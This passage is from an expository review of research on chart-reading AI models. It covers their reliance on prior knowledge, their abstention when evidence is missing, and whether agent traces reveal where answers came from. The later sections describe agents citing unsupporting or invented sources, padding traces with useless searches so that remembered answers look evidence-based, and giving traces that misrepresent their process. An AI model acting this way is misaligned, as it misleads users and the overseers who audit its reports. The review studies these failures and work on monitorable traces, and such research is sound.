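Comparing the three Qwen3-VL models partly tests whether larger models rely more on prior knowledge. Without the charts, the 8-, 32- and 235-billion-parameter models chose the correct fact 62.7%, 62.8% and 62.9% of the time, but their indices were +0.048, −0.496 and −0.358. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models differ in how strongly they favour facts, not in how many they know.

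The difference is less visible in their answers. The 8B model chose the fact 47% of the time and the chart's answer 33% of the time, while the 32B model chose the fact 51% of the time and the chart's answer 38%. The 8B model's index is higher largely because it read the anonymised charts much less well (46% against 73%), so it is scored against a lower baseline. Lee and colleagues also ran the models under different conditions, using versions of the 8B and 32B models compressed to 4 bits per parameter and reaching the 235B model through an outside service.

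Results from altered images other than charts don't show a consistent effect of model size in the Qwen3-VL family. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the familiar wrong answer to 23% of questions about whether something was present, compared with 62% for Qwen3-VL-8B. On counting questions, the rates were similar, at 86% for the 32B model and 83% for the 8B model.

In CVLAT's other model families, the largest models often followed the chart most. Claude Opus 4.7 followed it more than Sonnet 4.6, and Sonnet more than Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic doesn't disclose their sizes.

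### How people compare

Thirty people from the United States took CVLAT. On average, they chose the chart's answer 60.8% of the time and the factually correct answer 13.3% of the time. All thirty had a positive index, from +0.12 to +0.94.

People found the questions about as hard as those in VLAT. After correction for guessing, participants averaged 53.7% when scored on answers that matched the chart, compared with 51.9% in the original VLAT study. The altered charts are therefore unlikely to have confused people in general.

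When a chart contradicted a known fact, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 responded much as people do, choosing the fact 6% and 14% of the time. The other thirteen models chose it at least 31% of the time, more than twice the human average. Lee and colleagues write that the models with positive indices resolve the conflict much as people do, but GPT-5.5 has a positive index and chose the fact 38% of the time, nearly three times as often as people.

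The comparison between people and models is limited because the thirty people never answered the questions without the charts, so nobody knows how many of the facts they already knew. Someone who doesn't know which of two countries has the larger economy has no reason to doubt the chart. The human indices also aren't adjusted for reading ability and knowledge, so they aren't on quite the same scale as the models'.

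### What the test leaves out

Lee and colleagues set each model's reasoning to its lowest level to make the results more repeatable. For the Claude models, GPT-5.5 and the Groks, this meant no extended reasoning. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which had the best result, ran at a "low" setting, so it could reason more than most of the others. People often use these models with more reasoning, and the ranking might change if all of them had it. The ranking also depends on the prompt, since telling models to trust the chart raised the index substantially for some of them and hardly at all for others.

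Listing the fact as a multiple-choice option may remind a model of something it wouldn't have brought up itself. The published results group "Omit" with the distractors, so they don't show how often a model declined to choose between the chart and the fact.

The test doesn't vary the size of the contradiction. A chart that makes South Korea more populous than China is obviously wrong, and a model may have good reason not to follow it. A chart that puts a country's unemployment at 5.1% when the model learned 4.6% in training could be more recent. Models might follow charts more often in such cases, or they might fail to detect the difference and repeat the old number. Lee and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

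A chart can also conflict with a document the user supplies. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) tests this with 229 charts from ChartQA, each paired with a written report that supports a different answer. The prompt states that the two sources conflict and that neither has priority. Like the passages Barua and colleagues used, these reports don't test reliance on prior knowledge.

The fifteen models in CVLAT and the models that Seto and colleagues tested are all older than the leading models of December 2026. Models from the first half of 2026 behaved very differently from one another, so it is risky to guess how a newer one would behave, even within the same family.

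CVLAT's charts are also complete and legible, so a model that rarely overrides them with known facts may still do so when a legend entry is missing or two lines are too similar to tell apart.

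## Can models tell that a figure or table lacks the answer?

LegendBench (September 2026) tests whether a model notices a missing legend entry. Zhang and colleagues draw its charts with a program so that they know exactly what is missing. They change each chart's legend but keep its data and layout fixed, so they can trace changes in a model's answers to the legend. The test combines 900 base charts, including line, bar, pie and scatter charts, with different legends and questions to make 26,689 items. Some of the data comes from an existing collection of chart tables, and the rest is invented.

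### Changing only the legend

Some of the changes, such as moving the legend, shrinking it or reordering its entries, should not affect the answer. Others should make the model look at a different part of the chart. If the legend colours of "Finance" and another entry are swapped, the model should read the value for "Finance" from the other line. The researchers also give series nearly identical colours and mask part or all of the legend. When the remaining entries aren't enough to answer the question, the model should reply "I DON'T KNOW".

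Zhang and colleagues also break each question into a chain of smaller ones. To check the answer to "What is the value of 'Finance' in 2015?", they ask what colour the legend gives Finance, which line has that colour and what value that line has in 2015. Some chains end with a comparison or calculation. The model answers each question without seeing its other answers, and a chain counts as correct only if every answer in it is right.

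GPT-5.6-sol, the best of the twelve models, correctly answered 91% of the questions about reading the legend, 84% of those about matching entries to marks, 78% of those about values and 74% of those that needed reasoning. It got 84% of all individual questions right but answered every question correctly in only 52% of the chains. The researchers conclude that models often reach a correct final answer despite getting a step wrong. However, a chain is also harder simply because it requires several correct answers. If GPT-5.6-sol's errors at each step were independent, it would complete 57% of the chains that go from reading to matching to reasoning, and 45% of those that also include a value question. The observed 52% lies between these two figures.

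Some models handle a rearranged legend better than one that assigns entries to different marks. GPT-4.1-mini stayed correct in 61% of cases when the rearrangement should have made no difference, but gave the new correct answer in only 31% of cases when the assignments changed. GPT-5.6-sol did about equally well on both (77% and 80%).

### Counting good and bad abstentions

Abstention can go wrong in two ways, because a model may answer when it should abstain or abstain when it could answer. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 20 of them unanswerable, and a model abstains ten times. Eight of those abstentions are on unanswerable questions. Its abstention precision is 8 out of 10, or 80%, because that share of its abstentions was right. Its abstention recall is 8 out of 20, or 40%, because it caught that share of the unanswerable questions. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is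 low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 + 0.4} \approx 0.53$$

Plain accuracy would hide the problem. A model that never abstained would still be right to answer 80 of the 100 questions.

| Model | Individual questions correct | Abstention precision | Abstention recall | Abstention F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83.8% | 99.7% | 95.3% | 97.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.6% | 93.4% | 77.3% | 84.62 |
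| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 67.8% | 62.5% | 95.2% | 75.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.1% | 66.8% | 86.0% | 75.19 |
| GLM-4.6V | 64.6% | 82.0% | 46.6% | 59.42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.2% | 78.0% | 4.1% | 7.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0% | 52.4% | 85.7% | 65.04 |

GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, answered 64% of the questions correctly but abstained on only 4% of the unanswerable ones. GLM-4.6V had almost the same accuracy but abstained on nearly half of the unanswerable questions, so accuracy is a poor predictor of correct abstention. Gemini-2.5-Flash abstained on as many unanswerable questions as GPT-5.6-sol, but more than a third of its abstentions were on questions that could be answered from the chart. The other five models, four of which specialise in charts, never abstained correctly.

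GPT-5.6-sol, a model from 2026, recognised missing legend information very reliably under these conditions. But the fixed reply "I DON'T KNOW" suggests that the prompt offered abstention as an option, and models abstain much less when the prompt doesn't mention it.

### When only part of the legend is missing

Zhang and colleagues then tested Qwen3.5-27B on legends with different parts masked. The "needed entry" is the one for the series in the question.

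| What the legend still shows | Abstention precision | Abstention recall | Abstention F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% | 18% | 0.30 |
| One entry, not the needed one | 98% | 11% | 0.20 |
| Only the needed entry | 33% | 2% | 0.04 |
| Everything except the needed entry | 5% | 2% | 0.03 |

The model abstained on 18% of the unanswerable questions when the whole legend was removed and on 2% when only the needed entry was removed. The researchers conclude that judging whether partial evidence is enough is harder for the model than detecting that evidence is missing altogether.

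The 5% precision in the last row complicates this, because for every correct abstention, Qwen3.5-27B abstained about nineteen times on questions that the test counts as answerable despite a missing entry. A reader can sometimes answer these questions by elimination. If a chart has five lines and its legend names four of them, the fifth line must be the missing series. This wouldn't work for the French electricity chart, where two of the five lines have no legend entry.

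The low recall is also hard to reconcile with the same model's 77% in the main results. A different mix of masks can't explain the gap, because none of the four conditions had a recall above 18%. The study's main text gives no reason for it. The two experiments used different sets of charts, and the main one also includes legends with conflicting information, so the difference may come from the charts, the questions or the prompts. Until someone explains the gap, neither number is a good estimate of how often Qwen3.5-27B abstains in general. The comparison between partial and full masking is more reliable, because both come from the same experiment.

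It also fits the results of Lan and colleagues, whose models chose "unknown" far more often when noise ruined the picture than when large areas were blacked out. In both cases, the models mostly kept answering when part of the image was still clear.

### Guesses that don't come from memory

When a model answers a question about a masked legend, the chart doesn't support the answer, but the model isn't necessarily recalling a fact. Much of LegendBench's data is invented, so no model could have learned those values in training.

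Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that such an answer might instead come from a name's position in the legend. They asked Qwen3.5-27B where a series ranked in a chart, for instance whether its line ended highest or second highest. They rotated the legend so that each name appeared once in every position, which left the correct answer unchanged. The model was right 58% of the time when the name's position in the legend matched its rank, and 30% of the time when it didn't. In the mismatched cases, 36% of its answers gave the legend position, slightly more than the share that gave the correct rank.

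Some of those matches would happen by chance, but for 16% of the series, the model's answer followed the legend position through every rotation. On a chart with four series, a model choosing ranks at random would do that about 0.4% of the time ((1/4)⁴). The model was using legend position as a shortcut, which requires neither reading the lines nor knowing anything about the subject.

That experiment left the legend visible. With an entry masked, a model might instead choose the top line, the most prominent colour or the nearest label. It might also rely on a general expectation, since the invented series have realistic names such as "NVIDIA | Net Profit Margin". Researchers would need controls like those in CVLAT to show that an answer came from a remembered fact.

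### Asking about something the chart doesn't show

Even a complete chart lacks the answer when the user asks about something outside it. Wang and colleagues tested this in September 2025 with ChartHal, a set of 1,062 questions about charts from scientific papers. A normal question has an answer in the chart. A missing-information question fits the chart's subject but asks about a year, category or variable that the chart leaves out. A contradictory question starts from a false premise, and an irrelevant one is about another subject.

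OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the questions and people corrected them. The models answered in free text, with no warning in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable. GPT-4o marked each response. For a contradictory question, the model had to point out the false premise and could then either decline to answer or answer from the chart.

| Model | Normal | Missing information | Contradictory | Irrelevant |
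|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 79.9% | 16.0% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 30.8% | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 58.6% | 52.6% | 49.5% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o | 54.0% | 36.9% | 6.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.6% | 69.8% | 19.1% | 65.1% |

GPT-5 handled two-thirds of the normal questions correctly, but less than a third of those about missing information and a sixth of those with a false premise. Setting it to reason more changed these scores only slightly, to 70.7%, 29.1% and 19.5%. GPT-5-mini had the best score on normal questions but one of the worst on missing information, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the best score on missing information and a middling one on normal questions. This suggests that poor chart reading is not the only reason models invent answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training favours answering over judging whether a question has an answer.

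GPT-5 is the newest model in the ChartHal results, which are more than a year old. GPT-5.6-sol's score on LegendBench suggests that later models may do much better, but the two tests differ in their charts, questions and instructions.

### Abstaining without a hint

Whether a model abstains can depend on the instructions alone. Wang and colleagues gave two small models the unanswerable questions from CharXiv, with and without an instruction to say when a question was unanswerable. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 76.0% with the instruction and 1.4% without it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56.6% with it and 18.0% without. The researchers take this as a sign that such instructions make models abstain too readily. They may be right, but this comparison can't show it because it included no answerable questions, where abstaining would be a mistake.

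He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested models on answerable and unanswerable questions about photographs instead of charts. They removed questions whose wording gave away whether they were answerable. When the prompt only asked for an answer, three closed models abstained on an average of 16.3% of the unanswerable questions. When the prompt asked whether each question was answerable, they correctly said no to 94.9% of the unanswerable ones.

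Part of that gain came from a general tendency to reject questions, since the models also rejected almost a third of the answerable ones. But their overall accuracy in deciding whether to answer rose from 57% to 82%, so when asked, they could often tell whether a question was answerable.

He and Chen also looked for this distinction inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B while it was answering normally. They averaged the model's internal vectors separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, then scored new questions by which average they resembled more. Given one question of each kind, the score at one late layer would rank them correctly about 90% of the time. The model seldom abstained, even though this information was present in the network. He and Chen suspect that training rewards answers so heavily that the model gives one anyway. Their measurements fit that explanation but don't test it.

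### Removed, damaged and contradicted evidence

Models react differently depending on what is wrong with the evidence. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (April 2026), Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste altered long documents containing text, tables and charts so that some questions no longer had a reliable answer. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B on 837 answerable and 689 unanswerable questions.

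With a standard prompt, GPT-5 abstained on 2% of the unanswerable questions, Qwen on 4% and Claude on 17%. A prompt that described consequences for wrong answers raised these figures to 54%, 38% and 71%. It lowered GPT-5's and Claude's accuracy on the answerable questions by less than 3 points, and Qwen's accuracy rose slightly.

The researchers compared types of damage using Claude Sonnet 4.5 with this stronger prompt and step-by-step reasoning:

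| Change | Unanswerable questions | Claude abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence removed (hidden pages, blurred figures, masked regions) | 354 | 86.4% |
| Evidence corrupted (numbers erased or altered, table columns merged) | 196 | 71.4% |
| Question or document altered so that an answer is out of reach | 54 | 64.8% |
| Contradictory note added | 85 | 37.6% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when something is visibly absent but try to make sense of evidence that is present but faulty. In another part of their study, which used pictures from exam questions, Claude abstained on 26% of 80 questions when masks or cropping removed part of the picture and on 43% of 60 questions when darkness, blur or bars obscured it. These samples are small, but the results agree in direction with those for masked legends.

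Some of the failures to abstain in the table are not clearly mistakes. If someone changes a number in a table from 40 to 52, nothing on the page reveals the change, and a model asked what the table shows should answer 52. The researchers also erased other text, which may have made some of these questions unanswerable. The cases with contradictory notes are even less clear-cut, because the original evidence remained beside the notes. A good reply would report the value from the table and mention the conflicting note, but the test accepts only abstention as correct. Erased numbers and hidden pages better test whether a model notices that information is missing.

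### Tables with missing cells

Tables make up only part of that study, and the more direct tests are older. *TUBench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, October 2024) took 200 maths problems based on pictures of tables and, in each, hid one cell that the solution needed. One problem asks whether a football team's left midfielder or centre midfielder took more shots. The left midfielder took 29. The centre midfielder scored 19 goals, but the number of misses is hidden, so either player could have taken more.

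The models saw both the complete and the altered tables. Gemini-1.5-Pro correctly decided whether a problem was answerable 79% of the time and GPT-4o 71%. GPT-4 Turbo was right 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

If cells are hidden to make questions unanswerable, a model could learn to call any table with a blank cell unanswerable. A classifier that He and Chen trained on the tables alone, without the questions, identified the altered ones more than 99% of the time, which shows that this shortcut exists. To check whether the models took it, He and colleagues had already hidden cells that the problem didn't need. The models did about as well on those tables as on complete ones, so they weren't treating every blank as a reason to abstain. The shortcut is a bigger risk for models trained on tables with hidden cells.

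Tables can have faults other than blank cells. Madhusudhan and colleagues altered some tables by merging two or more columns under an ambiguous heading. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and counted any answer rated 4 or lower as an abstention. By that rule, the model abstained on 89.5% of the questions about merged columns. But they chose the cutoff that worked best on those same questions, which makes the result look better than it would on new ones.

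*RADAR* (2025) covers more kinds of fault, with 2,980 table-question pairs from nine fields. Programs inserted missing values, outliers, logical inconsistencies and other faults into real data. Leading models in June 2025 did reasonably well on the clean tables and significantly worse on the faulty ones. *RADAR* tests the analysis of imperfect data, so the right response may be to notice an impossible value and deal with it rather than to abstain.

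There is less evidence on tables than on legends. None of these results covers a model from the second half of 2026, and none shows whether a model remembered a value or guessed it.

### When a chart has more than one reading

Abstaining isn't always the best reply when a chart or table is ambiguous. If a table has two columns headed "Revenue", one before tax and one after, a model can give both values or ask which one the user means.

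LegendBench includes charts with similar colours, but the model must still follow the legend and find one correct answer. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a model reports that it can't tell the colours apart. Such reports matter because an encoding that looks clear to a person may be hard for a model. When Zhang and colleagues distinguished the areas of a chart by textures such as dots and hatching instead of colours, Qwen3.5-27B could still read the legend 83% of the time, but its accuracy at using the legend to find the right area fell from 80% to 50%.

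Madhusudhan and colleagues tested ambiguity more directly by rewording 48 exam questions, for instance by making more than one answer defensible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 46% of them. The scoring searched each response for phrases that signal abstention, so a response that asked a clarifying question or gave both readings without such a phrase would count as a failure. The 46% may therefore understate how often the model recognised the ambiguity.

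### Retrieved pages that lack the answer

Many systems first search for relevant pages and then ask a model to answer from them. If the search finds the wrong pages, the model should abstain. *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Moratelli, Davis and colleagues, April 2026) calls this deflection and tests it with 2,775 questions. Most are about photographs or facts from the web, and only 58 come from a collection of documents with charts and tables.

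The researchers kept only questions that four open models had all answered wrongly from memory. They then asked each question with no retrieved material, with helpful material, with both helpful and distracting material, and with distracting material alone. They told the models to rely only on the evidence provided. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order.

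| Material supplied | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 / 1.5 / 74.8 | 27.0 / 7.5 / 65.5 | 6.7 / 65.0 / 28.3 |
| Helpful only | 73.1 / 14.3 / 12.6 | 59.8 / 26.3 / 13.9 | 49.1 / 41.7 / 9.2 |
| Helpful and distracting | 59.5 / 15.0 / 25.5 | 51.0 / 28.5 / 20.5 | 32.1 / 59.4 / 8.5 |
| Distracting only | 4.1 / 61.2 / 34.7 | 1.7 / 76.1 / 22.2 | 0.7 / 88.3 / 11.1 |

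GPT-5 abstained on 61% of the questions when it had only distracting material, but on fewer than 2% when it had none. It answered 24% of the questions correctly without any material and 4% with the distracting material, which seems to have stopped it from giving many answers that it could recall. GPT-5 may apply the rule about using only the evidence when it is given pages, but treat a prompt without pages as an ordinary question. Claude Opus 4 abstained much more often in every condition, including on 42% of the questions when it had the helpful material.

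The results also show that an unsupported answer isn't necessarily a remembered fact. With no retrieved material, three-quarters of GPT-5's answers were wrong. Some may have been facts about the wrong thing, such as the height of a similar-looking building, and others may have been guesses.

Stricter instructions made models abstain more often, but sometimes also led to far fewer correct answers. When Moratelli and colleagues told Mistral-Small-3.1 to refuse unless the evidence fully supported an answer, it abstained on 98% of the questions with only distracting material, up from 58% without any such instruction. When the helpful material was also included, its correct answers fell from 58% to 9%. Claude Opus 4's fell by about 6 points with the same change.

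When the helpful evidence was an image, distracting text lowered accuracy more than distracting images did. Keye-1.5-8B answered 9% of these questions correctly with distracting images and 1% with distracting text. Claude Opus 4 answered 35% and 29% correctly. A model that finds the right chart may therefore still fail to use it if the search also returns misleading text.

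## Can an agent's trace show where an answer came from?

When an AI agent searches for charts and pages on its own, its trace records each step along with the final answer. The model writes everything in the trace except the tool results, so a number in a tool result came from outside the model. If a number first appears in the model's reasoning, the model read it from an image, calculated it, remembered it or made it up.

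### Following one trace

Suppose a user gives an agent a page with the French electricity chart and asks for nuclear output in 2015. The agent can crop images and search the web.

| Step | Written reasoning | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One of the five lines should be nuclear, so check the legend | Crop the legend | Three names (hydro, wind and gas), with the rest cut off by the edge of the page |
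| 2 | The original report may have the full chart | Search for the report's title | A press release with no figures |
| 3 | Another source may give the number | Search for French nuclear output in 2015 | An article about plant closures that doesn't give the output |
| 4 | Nuclear is the top line, at 417 | None | Final answer: "The chart shows 417 terawatt-hours." |

After step 1, the agent can't match nuclear power to a line, and neither search helps. In step 4, it then claims without evidence that nuclear is the top line and that its value is 417. That value is also suspiciously precise, because nobody can tell 417 from 412 by eye if the gridlines are 100 terawatt-hours apart.

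The trace shows that the answer is unsupported, but not exactly where it came from. The agent may have remembered the number, or it may have remembered only that France gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants, picked the top line for that reason, and estimated the value from the chart. Rerunning the agent on a counterfactual chart with a lower top line would help distinguish these two cases. If it still answers 417, it probably didn't get the number from the line.

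An oddly precise number can come from a tool's measurement rather than from memory. *ChartEvo* (October 2026) describes an agent that used a tool to measure part of a 3D stacked bar. The edges were unclear, so the tool returned a range instead of a single value. The agent took the midpoint and answered 22.2648 million, when the correct value was 20.1 million. The trace shows where the number came from, but the agent dropped the uncertainty.

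### Six silent failures

*Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (July 2026) examined 800 real traces. The researchers gave 200 tasks from MMSearch-Plus, a test that combines pictures with web search, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four models had the same instructions and tools and could make up to ten tool calls per task.

An AI judge then received the question, the image, the reference answer and the whole trace. It followed a written rubric to decide whether the final answer was correct and whether the trace contained any of six failures. For each failure, it had to give a short reason and point to the relevant steps. The examples below apply the six labels to the French chart.

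| Failure | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modality shortcut | Answers without making enough use of the image | Gives France's nuclear output without examining the chart |
| Phantom grounding | Cites a source that doesn't support the claim | Cites the article about plant closures for the 417 |
| Wrong evidence, right answer | Reaches a correct answer through a false step | Misreads the year but still gives the right number |
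| Over-retrieval laundering | Runs redundant searches, then answers from prior knowledge | Remembers the 417 after two useless searches |
| Cross-modal contradiction | Follows retrieved text that conflicts with the image | Repeats a web page's claim that output rose when the chart shows a fall |
| Provenance hallucination | Invents a source, date or web address | Cites a government report that no search returned |

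Two of these labels concern prior knowledge directly. In a modality shortcut, the agent either makes no tool call involving the image or describes the image superficially, then relies on the question's wording or what it already knows. This usually happens before any search. In over-retrieval laundering, the agent makes several calls during the search that contribute nothing but make a remembered answer look as if it rests on outside evidence. Users may trust an answer more when they see a list of searches above it.

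A judge has to infer both remembering and guessing from missing evidence in the trace. If nothing in the tool results supports the answer, the judge may conclude that the agent remembered it, but an agent that guessed would leave much the same trace.

### Correct answers with faulty traces

The agents didn't always give an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its tool calls on 76 of its 200 tasks, and some runs of the other models crashed. The main results therefore cover only traces with a substantive answer.

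| Model | Tasks answered (of 200) | Correct | Correct with no failure flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 124 | 61.3% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 136 | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 133 | 31.6% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o | 175 | 22.9% | 22.3% |

The most accurate model also has the largest gap between the last two columns, partly because it had more correct answers for the judge to flag. The judge flagged about 12% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers and 10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but these are only nine and four traces.

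Most of the flags were on wrong answers, and the type of failure varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o mainly cited pages that didn't support their claims or followed text that contradicted the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro had these failures least often but had the highest rate of modality shortcuts. It tended to identify the picture without running a reverse image search, which finds web pages with the same or a similar picture, and then answer. When it misidentified the picture, the judge could count this as a shortcut.

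That label doesn't quite fit, because Gemini 3.1 Pro did look at the picture. A model takes in an image through its encoder, without a tool call, so the trace doesn't record whether the model looked at it. An agent that identified the picture by sight could leave the same trace as one that ignored it.

### What the blank-image rerun proves

To check whether the correct answers depended on the picture, the researchers replaced each image with a white one of the same size and ran the agents again. Of 208 answers that the judge had originally marked correct, 206 were no longer correct. The other two came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions whose text contained enough information to answer them.

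So the agents could rarely have answered these questions from the wording alone. But the test doesn't show that their answers came from the evidence they found. Suppose an agent recognises a bridge in a photograph and gives its opening year from prior knowledge. With a blank image it couldn't identify the bridge, so it would fail the question, even though it never looked up the year.

The researchers didn't rerun the agents with the original images, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the losses, but it is very unlikely to explain 206 of 208. They also tested only correct answers, so the results don't show how the agents arrived at the wrong ones.

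The result may not hold for charts. Chart questions tend to name their subject, whereas many picture questions refer to something like "this bridge". A model can therefore answer "Which planet has the larger diameter?" as easily with a blank image as with a chart. In *MIRAGE*, models kept most of their accuracy on six established tests without the images.

### Judges disagree about the use of prior knowledge

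The researchers had two other AI judges re-examine 100 of the traces, one from the same model family as the main judge and one from a different family. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of traces on which the judges agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each flagged traces at random at its own rate. Suppose each judge flags 10 of 100 traces. By chance, they would both flag 1% of the traces and both leave 81% unflagged, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is therefore 0 if they actually agree on 82% of traces and 1 if they agree on all of them.

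| Judgement | Kappa, same family | Kappa, different family | Agreement, different family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 0.916 | 0.817 | 98% |
| Modality shortcut | 0.260 | 0.031 | 25% |
| Over-retrieval laundering | 0.565 | 0.301 | 66% |
| Phantom grounding | 0.620 | 0.260 | 75% |
| Cross-modal contradiction | 0.513 | 0.467 | 79% |
| Provenance hallucination | 0.322 | 0.322 | 96% |
| Wrong evidence, right answer | Undefined | Undefined | 99% |

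The judges from different families agreed on whether an answer was correct, but their agreement on whether the agent had taken a modality shortcut was barely above chance. A kappa of 0.031 with 25% agreement implies that about 23% agreement was expected by chance. One judge must therefore have applied the label to at most 23% of the traces and the other to at least 77%, so they must have understood it very differently. One may have required a tool call that examined the image, while the other accepted that the agent could have looked at the image without one.

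Agreement on laundering was better but still weak. The agreement in the last two rows is not very informative, because hardly any traces had those failures and the judges could agree by almost never using the labels.

This disagreement makes the 54.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro less certain than the 61.3%. The 54.0% counts only answers without a flag, so it would probably have been much lower with a judge that flagged shortcuts in three-quarters of all traces. The study gives good evidence that agents can reach correct answers through faulty steps, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often they answer from prior knowledge.

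### What a better search tool changed

The researchers also ran the agents without reverse image search and compared the results. Adding the tool changed accuracy and the failure rates by these numbers of percentage points:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +16.5 | +18.9 | +4.8 | +13.9 |
| Modality shortcut | −10.1 | −6.5 | −0.3 | −23.2 |
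| Over-retrieval laundering | −35.4 | −15.6 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Phantom grounding | +1.8 | +16.6 | −2.0 | +18.9 |
| Cross-modal contradiction | +9.1 | +8.3 | −2.0 | +13.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of laundering fell by 35 points when it had a way to identify what a picture showed, although it had the same prior knowledge in both conditions. This supports the view that models use prior knowledge to fill gaps, because better evidence should have made less difference if strong priors were the whole problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate changed little, probably because it could already identify many of the pictures from the images alone.

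The three other models also cited irrelevant pages or contradicted the image more often with the tool, which gave them more evidence and so more opportunities to misuse it.

These changes are probably more reliable than the failure rates, since a judge that defines laundering too broadly would do so in both conditions. But the comparison covers only tasks that the agents answered, and the tool may have changed which tasks they answered.

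### Did the agent open the right figure?

Checking whether an agent opened a particular figure is easier than deciding whether it relied on memory. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, April 2026) makes this check for questions about scientific papers. Each of its 102 tasks is a series of questions that requires an agent to find several papers and combine information from their figures and tables. Experts listed the figures and tables needed for each question. For the questions an agent got right, the researchers calculated the share of those figures and tables that appeared in its trace.

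For example, one correct answer might require two figures and another might require one table. An agent that opened the table but only one of the figures would score 67%, because it opened two of the three required items.

| Model | Required evidence opened when the answer was correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 84.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.8% |
| Grok-4.1 | 80.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69.4% |
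| Qwen3-VL-235B (instruct version) | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (thinking version) | 48.6% |
| GLM-4.5V | 29.3% |
| Two human experts | 86.9% |

Dong and colleagues suggest that the models with low scores relied more on prior knowledge or guessing. This is plausible, particularly because the test uses well-known papers in machine learning and computer vision, whose results a model may have seen in training. But even the experts missed 13% of the required evidence, and an agent can find the right answer without opening a figure because papers often repeat a figure's main number in the text. GLM-4.5V's 29% is so far below the human score that this repetition probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

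An agent can also open a figure and misread it. The researchers traced each failed task to its earliest error. Misread figures and faulty reasoning made up a larger share of these errors for GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.5 than for weaker models, which more often failed to find the right paper.

An agent can also answer correctly when none of its crops show the object it was asked about. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu et al., 2025) tested two open agents, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on finding small objects in large photographs. GPT-4o judged that at least one crop contained an object from the question for only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's.

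Hou and colleagues conclude that the agents often guessed from clues such as the answer options. The agents may instead have seen the object in the full photograph, which they had from the beginning, without any help from the crop. Either way, the trace misrepresents how the agent found the answer. Even a crop of the right area doesn't prove that the agent used it. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (November 2026) cites several studies which found that agents trained to use image tools improve mostly through their own abilities, not through the images the tools return.

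### Making chart traces easier to check

Some chart agents produce traces that contain more of the necessary evidence. *ChartAgent* (2025) attaches an evidence package to each answer. For a question about one year on a line chart, the package includes the location of the year's label, screenshots of the guide lines drawn from the data point to the axis, and the readings taken from them. Someone who doubts the answer can repeat each step and find any that went wrong.

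Sinha, Frunza and colleagues trained small models to divide their reasoning into three parts (*Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, September 2026). The model first names the type of chart, then rebuilds the data table, and finally explains how it calculated the answer from the table. A reader can then tell whether a wrong answer came from a wrong cell or from bad arithmetic.

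In the French example, the agent would have to write a column of values for nuclear power before answering, and a reader could compare those values with the lines in the chart. But the model writes the table itself, so it can put a remembered number there as easily as in the final answer. The format makes an unsupported number easier to find, but someone still has to check the table against the chart.

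*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a similar link between claims and evidence for AI systems that do research. If an agent writes that a method improved accuracy by 4.2 points, the record would connect that sentence to the experiment log, so a reviewer could search for claims whose evidence is missing or contradictory.

### Finding the first unsupported claim

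Long traces are hard to audit because agents try many ideas that they later drop. An unsupported guess does no harm if the agent then checks it, but it can spoil the answer if the agent treats it as established in later steps.

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (June 2026) looked for errors in 2,790 traces from GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents were answering difficult research questions, mostly from web pages. AI models proposed errors and experts reviewed them. About 68% of all traces, and 36.9% of those that ended in a correct answer, contained at least one harmful error.

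That last figure is much higher than the roughly 8% of correct answers that the judge flagged in *Silent Failures*. The tasks, models and definitions of an error differed, so neither percentage is a general rate of faulty reasoning behind correct answers.

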